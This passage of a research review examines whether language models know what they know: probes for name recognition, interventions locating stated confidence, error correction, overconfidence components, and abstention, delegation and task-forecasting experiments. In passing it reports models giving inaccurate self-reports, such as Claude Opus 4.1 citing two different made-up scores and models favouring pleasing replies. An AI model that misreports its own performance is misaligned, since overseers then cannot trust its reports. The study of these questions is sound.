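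Whether a model refuses also depends on what it has learned to do when it doesn't recognize a name. In Brzezinka's comparison, the largest models from three other families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could tell real names from invented ones in all of them. Gemma declined to answer more than half of the time when asked about real people, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. This looks more like caution about biographies than a difference in knowledge.

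### Familiarity and knowledge

A recognition signal could be specific to a model or could just reflect how famous a name is. Brzezinka's comparison included two base models and versions of them trained further on Polish text. With the further training, the correlation between the familiarity score and a Polish name's Wikipedia page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The names and questions were the same, so the difference must come from what the models had learned.

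However, the further training brought the scores closer to a public measure of popularity, which another model could also learn. Ashuach and colleagues' probes similarly got much of their signal from names and nouns that other models would recognize. But familiarity is more than popularity, since in the largest Bielik and Qwen3 models it still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type.

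*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found "entity cells" in the early layers of Qwen2.5 models, each linked to a particular person, place or other entity. The same cell ranked first for an entity's acronym and full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. Suppressing a cell mainly affected the model's answers about that cell's entity, but the effect was less clear in Qwen3.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify which fact is needed. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so its activations at the name are identical whether the rest of the sentence is about the director or the release date. Those activations can reflect how much the model has learned about the movie, but it can estimate whether it knows a particular fact only after combining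 the name with the words that follow.

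## Where stated confidence is computed inside the model

Recognizing a name can't fully explain why a model writes "90%" after an answer, so researchers have traced the computation from the answer to the words or number that express confidence. They want to know whether stated confidence comes directly from the signals that produced the answer or from a separate evaluation of it.

### First-order and second-order accounts

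The distinction comes from research on human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who must say whether something is moving left or right. On a first-order account, one internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence. Suppose that rightward motion has the value 1, leftward motion has the value −1, and the person senses this value plus random noise with a variance of 1. If the sensed value $x$ is positive, the person chooses "right", and the chance that this is correct is

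$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}.$$

A value of 0.5 gives 73% confidence. Every positive value gives more than 50%, so this person can be unsure but can never conclude that the choice was probably a mistake. But real people often notice their errors on simple tasks almost immediately, without any feedback.

On a second-order account, confidence depends on a separate signal, related to the one behind the choice but with partly different noise. If this signal points strongly to the left after the person has chosen "right", confidence can fall below 50%. Fleming and Daw describe this as computationally equivalent to judging someone else's performance from one's own view of the stimulus, their choice and an estimate of their reliability.

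They also describe an intermediate account, in which evidence that arrives after the choice is added to the original signal. If the first sample is 0.5 and the next is −1.5, confidence in "right" falls from 73% to 12%. Noticing an error therefore rules out the simplest first-order account but doesn't establish a second-order one.

In a language model, the closest equivalent of the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. The analogy is loose for open-ended questions. A model might answer "Canberra" after giving it a probability of only 20% and spreading the rest over many other cities. It could then report 20% confidence, which implies that the answer is probably wrong, without evaluating the answer a second time. But if the model always writes its most likely answer, the first-order signal can't favor a different one.

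### The token after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a chat model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The model first answered each question. The researchers then gave it a new prompt containing, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The chosen categories separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

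The order matters because, at the line break, Gemma has read the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If it works out its confidence only on request, the activations there should contain no confidence signal for researchers to change. The researchers tested this in four ways:

- *Steering.* They calculated the average difference in activations between the 25 most confident and the 25 least confident cases, all with right answers, and added or subtracted it.
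- *Patching.* They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered confidence to the bottom category. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer.
- *Noising.* They replaced the activations at one position with an average over confident and unconfident cases.
- *Swapping.* They copied the activations at one position from one question to another.

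The first three tests gave the following results:

| Position | Steering | Patching | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Line break just after the answer | Strong effect, peaking at layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 |
| Next token | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon, just before the rating | Strong effect, peaking at layers 30–35 | Nearly complete recovery in late layers | Partial disruption after layer 30 |

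The contrast between the first two rows is the main evidence against a first-order account. Changing the activations at the colon before the answer, which determine the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence, but changing those at the line break did. At layer 25, restoring the activations at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none.

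Swapping activations between questions helps rule out that the interventions merely disrupted the model. Replacing the line break's activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how the information moves. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, the same as a control. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at earlier layers (22–28).

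They conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked for a rating. The evaluation may not be entirely automatic, because the prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier, which might have suggested that an evaluation was coming.

Information about confidence can also reach the rating without passing through the line break. With the longer prompt, preventing all later tokens from reading the answer's last token changed 50% of the ratings. When only the line break could read it, 20% changed, so the line break could carry much, but not all, of the information. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, restoring the line break's activations brought back confidence, but adding noise to them had no effect. The end of the written reasoning also carried information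 about confidence, which may have compensated for what the noise removed.

Six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the highest, together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The 38% comes from layer 40, well past the layers where interventions at the line break had their largest effects, so it doesn't measure how much the retrieved signal explains. The six summaries also describe only the tokens the model wrote, not how it divides its probability among competing answers, so some of the 38% could reflect answer consistency.

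Experiments on models that process images as well as text give less favorable results. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid increasing shares of a model's written reasoning before the model stated its confidence. It reports that confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then went back up when all of the reasoning was hidden. Replacing the reasoning with quite different text also barely changed the distribution of ratings. These results do not necessarily contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that a text model's confidence became less informative without its reasoning, because the distribution of ratings can stay the same while the ratings become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

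### Noticing and correcting mistakes

If the stored signal is an evaluation of the answer, it should also help a model notice its mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

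The table shows how well several signals predicted whether Gemma would accept an answer:

| Signal | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| Stated confidence | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.986 | 0.958 |

The probe predicted Gemma's verdict from activations that came before the request to check the answer, so the verdict was largely settled by then. Among wrong answers, token probability barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject. This is evidence against the simplest first-order account, but these figures measure how well the signals predict Gemma's verdict, which was often wrong.

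A second result comes closer to showing that the model knows what it knows. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence barely predicted which ones were right (AUROC 0.524), but a probe of the activations at the line break did somewhat better (0.614). The activations therefore contained a little information that Gemma's stated confidence did not reflect about whether it could find the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recognizing that a recalled answer is wrong, which people can do even when they can't recall the right one.

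They also checked whether the signal only measured question difficulty. They estimated Gemma's P(IK) for each question from 20 sampled answers, then used P(IK), stated confidence, token probability and the verdict to predict whether the second answer would be right. Adding the line-break probe raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934, so the probe contained information about the particular answer beyond how often Gemma usually gets the question right.

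Their other argument is weaker. The direction that predicted P(IK) was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted the verdict, which they take as evidence that the two signals are independent. But Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, and most pairs of directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also give correlated predictions if the activations along them vary together.

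The interventions again showed a causal role. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages nearly eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Noising the line break alone had no effect. Noising the answer's last token seriously impaired it, and noising both positions impaired it more at some middle layers. The two positions seem to carry overlapping copies of the signal, so the copy at the line break can support error detection but isn't necessary for it.

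The same evaluation also works on answers Gemma didn't write. The researchers gave Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o, labeled "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma favors its own answers, because its own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. They also occur on questions it usually can't answer, while it could answer most of the questions paired with GPT-4o's answers.

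The result fits Fleming and Daw's comparison between judging oneself and judging someone else. It also means that a model can use what it knows to reject an answer without reporting on itself. Another model given the same question and answer might have rejected it too, and the study did not compare Gemma with another model.

### Components that raise confidence

Stated confidence is often too high, so some step between evaluating an answer and producing the rating may add confidence that the evaluation doesn't justify. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the rating, the researchers measured how strongly the model favored high numbers over low ones.

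They then took the questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In some cases, the model's confidence rating was much lower, although the answer was now correct. The researchers used these cases to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the original high rating. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and many were the same for different sets of questions.

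To reduce overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues changed the top ten components in two ways. They either replaced each component's output with an average or steered it away from the direction associated with high ratings. The table gives the calibration error, with the best of several steering strengths:

| Questions and model | Before | Output replaced | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
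| PopQA, Llama | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| NQOpen, Qwen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| NQOpen, Llama | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| MMLU, Llama | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These large improvements in calibration don't show that the models got better at telling which answers were right. Qwen answered 20.3% of the NQOpen questions correctly. Stating 20.3% confidence every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.162, and the best steering gave 0.159. On MMLU, where Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, a constant 62.5% would have scored 0.234, better than the 0.263 it got with steering. The intervention seems to have mostly lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

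A simple formula that adjusts the stated confidence, fitted to a record of right and wrong answers, reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA to 0.008 without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues treat the improvement from changing only ten components as further evidence that these components cause high ratings. They did not aim to outperform methods like this formula.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control experiment to test what the components respond to, and concluded that the model is confident "in what it said, not in what is true." When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". The researchers replaced answers like this with the right answer, another wording of it ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or something unrelated ("board game"). All four replacements reduced the preference for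 high numbers by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on the researchers' scale.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Gemma, whose confidence was much lower for unrelated answers than for plausible ones. Gemma knew the answers to most of those questions, whereas Zhao and colleagues selected questions that Qwen got wrong and on which replacing its answer reduced its confidence. If Qwen doesn't know that Feilden was a politician, "politician" may seem no more likely to it than "priest".

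The selection also limits the conclusion about correctness. In other cases, replacing the wrong answer with the right one made Qwen more confident, and none of the ten most important components were the same. Correct answers may therefore raise Qwen's confidence through other components.

The components that raised confidence also differed from those that recalled facts, with only about three of the top ten in common. Cacioli cites a similar result by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in perpendicular directions in a model's activations. A model can therefore contain information about whether it is right and still state a confidence level that mostly reflects something else.

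### Correctness or belief

Lu found that probes which predict whether an answer is right can follow the model's belief instead of correctness when the two conflict.

Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a given role. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, chose one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave either "yes" or "no" at least 70% probability for each answer. The important cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it accepted, such as 197 for 14 times 14.

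Lu calculated two directions from the activations at the end of the answer, before the model had seen the request to judge it. One was the average difference between accepted and rejected answers, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. The other was the average difference between right and wrong answers, with accepted and rejected ones weighted equally. Lu then tested the directions found in mathematics on the movie questions, and vice versa.

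On the conflicting cases, where the model rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, the belief direction predicted whether the model would accept an answer with an AUROC between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC between 0.167 and 0.441, below chance in all eight comparisons. Because acceptance and correctness are opposites in these cases, a score below chance for correctness is a score above chance for belief, so the supposed correctness direction was tracking whether the model accepted the answer.

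The same pattern appeared when Lu applied the directions to academic questions and to questions about common misconceptions. The probability and length of the answers did not explain the original result.

This is a serious problem for probes presented as truth detectors, but less serious for the question of whether models know what they know. Lu kept only questions for which a model had produced both right and wrong answers, and some of the right answers the model rejected were probably lucky guesses. If a model rarely gives the right answer and rejects it when it does, its low confidence correctly reflects that it doesn't know the answer. Accepting wrong answers is the real failure, because the model's belief is then unrelated to the truth.

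Lu's cases are also unusual by design, so they don't show how often an ordinary probe would be misled. The study did not intervene on the directions, so it doesn't show that they influence what the model reports.

### How far this shows an internal route

The steering, patching and swapping experiments changed a model's stated confidence by changing its activations while leaving the visible text the same. This is good evidence that stated confidence depends partly on an internal state. The experiments meet the requirement of an internal route better than a successful probe does, because probes also found information about confidence at positions where interventions had no effect.

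But the state could represent how hard the question is. The steering direction was calculated by comparing answers rated "Almost certain" with answers rated "No chance", and the first group probably came from easier questions. Swapping has the same problem, because if the activations at the line break meant only "this is a hard question", copying them to an easy question would still lower the rating. The P(IK) control shows that the error-detection signal also depends on the particular answer, but an outsider with similar knowledge might evaluate that answer in the same way.

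These experiments also don't demonstrate second-order inference as Fleming and Daw define it. Their definition requires a system to infer the state of the decision-maker, which they contrast with "a passive sensitivity to the difficulty of the decision." A model that checks whether "Canberra" fits a question about Australia's capital needs knowledge of Australia but doesn't need to represent how reliable its own recall is.

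The experiments also concern confidence in an answer that already exists, which is closer to P(True) than to P(IK), so they don't explain how a model could judge whether it knows something before it answers. The late-layer signal that Fu and colleagues reported for such advance judgments may have a different source.

A stronger test would teach a model some new facts and compare its activations at the line break before and after, with the same questions and the same right answers in the prompt. If the signal rose only for the facts the model had learned, difficulty could not explain the change. Copying the new activations into the original model would then show whether they raise its stated confidence. The comparison could also help explain why Fu and colleagues' model learned new facts without saying more often that it knew them. Its internal signal may not have changed, or it may have changed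 without affecting what the model reported.

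## Acting on confidence by delegating or declining

A model that is unsure of an answer can give a low percentage as its confidence, decline to answer, or pass the question to someone else. Some researchers prefer to study when models decline or delegate. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) argues that language models are badly suited to giving trustworthy self-reports, because they can imitate the many descriptions of introspection in human writing and have learned to give plausible and pleasing replies.

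Animals can't describe their confidence, so psychologists give them memory or perception tasks of varying difficulty and let them opt out of any trial. An animal that mostly opts out of trials it would have failed earns more rewards than one that opts out at random. Models can take the same kind of test, which scores their choices and ignores what they say about their confidence. But animals and models could also succeed by opting out of whatever looks hard, so these tests need controls for difficulty too.

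### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as possible together. The model first sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and a record of which ones the teammate got right. It then answers or delegates each new question. Ackerman had already tested the model alone on the new questions and could compare its choices with what it had gotten right.

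The measure is a partial correlation, which removes the influence of other variables. With a single control $z$, the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that answering correlates at 0.4 with being right, and that both correlate at 0.5 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation is then $(0.4 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2$, half the original correlation.

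Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, answer type, length and, on the science questions, human-rated difficulty. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of the percentage of college-educated people who would know the answer.

The partial correlation between choosing to answer and having been right was at most about 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The sets covered science reasoning and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Neither the subject nor the form made a significant difference. Newer models generally did better, but few showed a reliable effect on all four sets.

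This measure depends on both how good a model's confidence is and whether the model uses it. The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model that followed them perfectly would have delegated many questions it could answer. Ackerman therefore also calculated the partial correlation between the model's choices and the entropy, or spread, of its earlier answer probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

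Models also relied on misleading clues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, given the models' accuracy. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on them. This mistake would make sense if the models were relying on a general idea of which questions ought to be hard rather than an accurate sense of what they know.

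The practical benefit was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even when the teammate was much better.

The game did reduce the problem it was designed to avoid. When Ackerman asked models to rate their confidence directly, the ratings followed the surface features of the questions more closely than the models' choices in the game did, and in most cases followed entropy less closely. The explanations that models volunteered could also be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 had no record of its score on the earlier questions, but gave it as 22% at one point and 64% at another.

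However, the experiment doesn't control for how hard each question is for other language models, or compare a model's choices with another model's entropy. It gives fairly good evidence that models act on something related to their own uncertainty, but other models could share most of that uncertainty.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether models can anticipate their own answers. The model is told that an earlier answer, which it can't see, was wrong, and is asked to answer again. Three GPT models switched answers more often in this case than after a neutral request, and none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested could explain the pattern.

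### Four phases of answering and abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study that Kumaran also led, tested four models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It had four phases:

| Phase | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Choose one of four answers | GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time |
| 2. Free abstention | Choose an answer or a fifth option, to abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the rest right |
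| 3. Steering | As in phase 2, with Gemma 3 27B's activations altered | Abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0% |
| 4. Instructed thresholds | Abstain if confidence is below a given percentage | Confidence and the threshold had similar effects on GPT-4o |

The first phase measured the model's confidence before it had the option to abstain. The researchers used the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled by one common rule to match accuracy on separate questions. They also asked the model to state its confidence by choosing one of ten categories.

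In the second phase, GPT-4o became about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain with each 10-point increase in its baseline confidence. The standardized effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any measure of the question's wording or meaning.

Confidence had a large effect on whether GPT-4o abstained, but it abstained only somewhat more often on questions it didn't know than on those it did. Assuming its answers would have matched those from the first phase, it abstained on about 53% of the questions it would have answered correctly and 63% of those it would have missed. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could have abstained because no option looked right, without judging its own knowledge.

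In the third phase, the researchers compared Gemma's activations in 25 cases where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with those in 25 where the preference was weak. Gemma was right in all 50. Adding the difference to its activations reduced abstention, and subtracting it increased abstention. The abstention rate varied by 59.5 percentage points in total. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from moving probability from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma acted on a given level of confidence.

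These figures are weaker evidence about confidence than they seem. The researchers chose the cases by how far the best answer was ahead of option five, the abstention option, so the direction they found could partly represent a tendency to choose option five. The 67% also follows partly from the setup, because Gemma always chose its most probable option and so abstained whenever that was option five. Steering also did little to make Gemma better at choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% when it answered 93% of the set and 59.2% when it answered only a third.

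In the fourth phase, the researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100%. These are the trials in which confidence explained GPT-4o's abstentions much better than question difficulty did. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold $T$ at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, given confidence $C$, was roughly

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, a model that followed the instruction exactly would start to abstain when the threshold passed 80%. The fitted switching points were 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. All four were therefore more cautious than their instructions required at that level, although the models may not have had access to the rescaled confidence that the researchers used.

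Abstention also depended on the wording of the instructions. Gemma rarely abstained with the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

### Knowledge of uncertainty without further knowledge of the truth

The study also tested whether Gemma's decision to abstain drew on information that neither confidence measure captured. Gemma's activations in the first phase, recorded just before it chose an answer, predicted whether it would abstain in the second phase. The AUROC was 0.77 even after everything that the rescaled probability and stated confidence could predict was removed. Controlling for the probabilities of all four options and for features of the question barely changed the result.

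To test whether the extra information was hidden knowledge of which answers were right, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the same activations whether Gemma's answer was right. They then removed the part of the probe's prediction that the two confidence measures already contained. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, essentially chance. They conclude that Gemma's abstentions depend on its internal confidence and not on privileged access to the correct answer.

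The conclusion fits the earlier evidence that confidence often follows how firmly a model favors an answer. But the correctness probe was weak, with an AUROC of only 0.59, so removing the two measures left little to test. A better probe might find knowledge of correctness that this one missed. The rest of the abstention signal is unexplained, though it could be a general reluctance to commit to certain kinds of answer.

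### Forecasting success on longer tasks

Declining is most useful when an attempt takes substantial resources or a failure does damage, as in programming tasks with many steps. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. They turned off written reasoning so that models couldn't solve the problems first. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. This skill improved with general ability among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models.

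In a second experiment, models received nine offers of work in a row. Each offer paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. A model that accepted an offer learned the result before seeing the next. The chance of success was 50%, so accepting every offer earned nothing on average. A model that accepted 70% of the tasks it could do and 40% of those it couldn't would earn $0.5 \times 0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.15$ dollars per offer.

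The models' decisions were roughly rational given the percentages they stated. Each model accepted almost every offer above some level of confidence and declined almost every offer below it. The models lost money because their estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience, mainly by accepting fewer offers, since their ability to tell which tasks they would get right improved only slightly.

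This experiment can't detect model-specific knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a judge who knew only the shared difficulty of the tasks would have made every decision correctly.

The third experiment used 499 problems from real software projects. Models could take up to 70 actions on each problem and gave a new estimate after every action. Only four of ten models were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail at the end than after the first step, although their progress should have been informative. Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved discrimination, but it also rose gradually on tasks they failed. Models that reasoned at length did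 no better than the others, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' report that long reasoning can improve performance while making self-assessment worse.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of the same model made each forecast, either from the task and the existing code alone or after also seeing the proposed solution. In a variant of the second condition, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before making its forecast.

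| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the solution seemed to make the forecasts slightly less informative, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the copy that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success because the task required the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. The other copy saw a plausible solution and gave 82%, but the solution failed. The first copy had identified a specific fact the model might not know, though another programmer could have pointed out the same risk without knowing anything about this model.

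Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the forecasts by about the same amount on successes and failures. A simple rescaling of the original forecasts gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs. Claude's forecasts fell twice as far on failures as on successes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts partway through the attempts. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was similar whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. The forecaster was reading another copy's work without access to the activations behind it, so the result is more about how well a model reviews such work than whether it can monitor itself.

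An outsider can also forecast success on this kind of task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) gives each agent an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and estimates the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

An agent with ability 1 would have a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method estimated difficulty from features of the task and gave useful predictions for unseen tasks. It applies the threshold explanation, with one number for the agent and one for the task. A model's own forecasts would have to be more accurate than this method's to show that the model has additional information about itself, and neither study of forecasts made that comparison. The newest models in both studies are about a year old, so current models may forecast better.

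### Whether a model must represent its uncertainty as its own

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that uncertainty can guide an animal's action even if the animal doesn't represent itself as uncertain. Suppose a monkey has to press one lever for a dense pattern and another for a sparse one, while a third lever always gives a small reward. When the pattern is ambiguous, the monkey is only weakly inclined to press either of the first two, so it presses the third. On this explanation, the monkey needs beliefs about the pattern and a desire for food, but no thoughts about its own state of mind. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* cites Carruthers in support of a similar claim about language models.

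The objection applies to the abstention study. If a model gives 30% to "Canberra", 25% to "Sydney" and 35% to the abstention option, it abstains because that option has the highest probability. It would answer "Canberra" if that probability were high enough, so its choice can depend on its confidence without the model representing that it is unsure.

Ackerman tried to rule out this kind of competition with a version of the game in which the model first outputs only whether to answer or delegate, and sees the question again if it chose to answer. The possible answers therefore no longer competed with the decision to delegate for the same token. The effect shrank, but most of the models tested still showed it. A defender of Carruthers could reply that the model still computed the strength of its likely answers internally and acted on that.

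Kumaran's team found that stated confidence and the rescaled answer probability each helped predict abstention in all four models, even though stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The team suggests that a model evaluates its answer separately from producing it, and that both processes affect the decision to abstain. But the two measures could also each improve the prediction if they were noisy readings of a single signal. The researchers say their evidence is consistent with a separate evaluation but doesn't establish one.

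The best reply to Carruthers is that models can use their uncertainty in several unrelated ways. They can state it as a percentage, weigh it against a teammate's record, use it to accept or decline paid work, and compare it with a threshold they have just been given. A weak inclination toward each answer explains why a monkey presses the third lever, but it doesn't so easily explain how a model relates the strength of its inclination to a stated threshold such as 70%. This flexibility suggests that the model represents something like the chance that an answer is right.

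Even so, a high threshold might simply make abstaining more attractive, without the model comparing two percentages. GPT-4o's switching point of 46% at 80% confidence fits that explanation at least as well. Also, the chance that an answer is right is a fact about the answer, and a model could represent it without attributing any uncertainty to itself.

One way to test whether a model attributes its uncertainty to itself would be to tell it that another system, with different knowledge, will answer the question. A model that makes this attribution should then rely less on its own uncertainty and take into account the other system's likely knowledge. If the model instead acts only on the strength of its own likely answers, its choices should stay much the same.

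Carruthers's objection only slightly weakens the argument about human writing, because that argument doesn't require a model to represent its state as its own. A monkey that presses the third lever because it can't remember the pattern is still responding to the state of its own memory.
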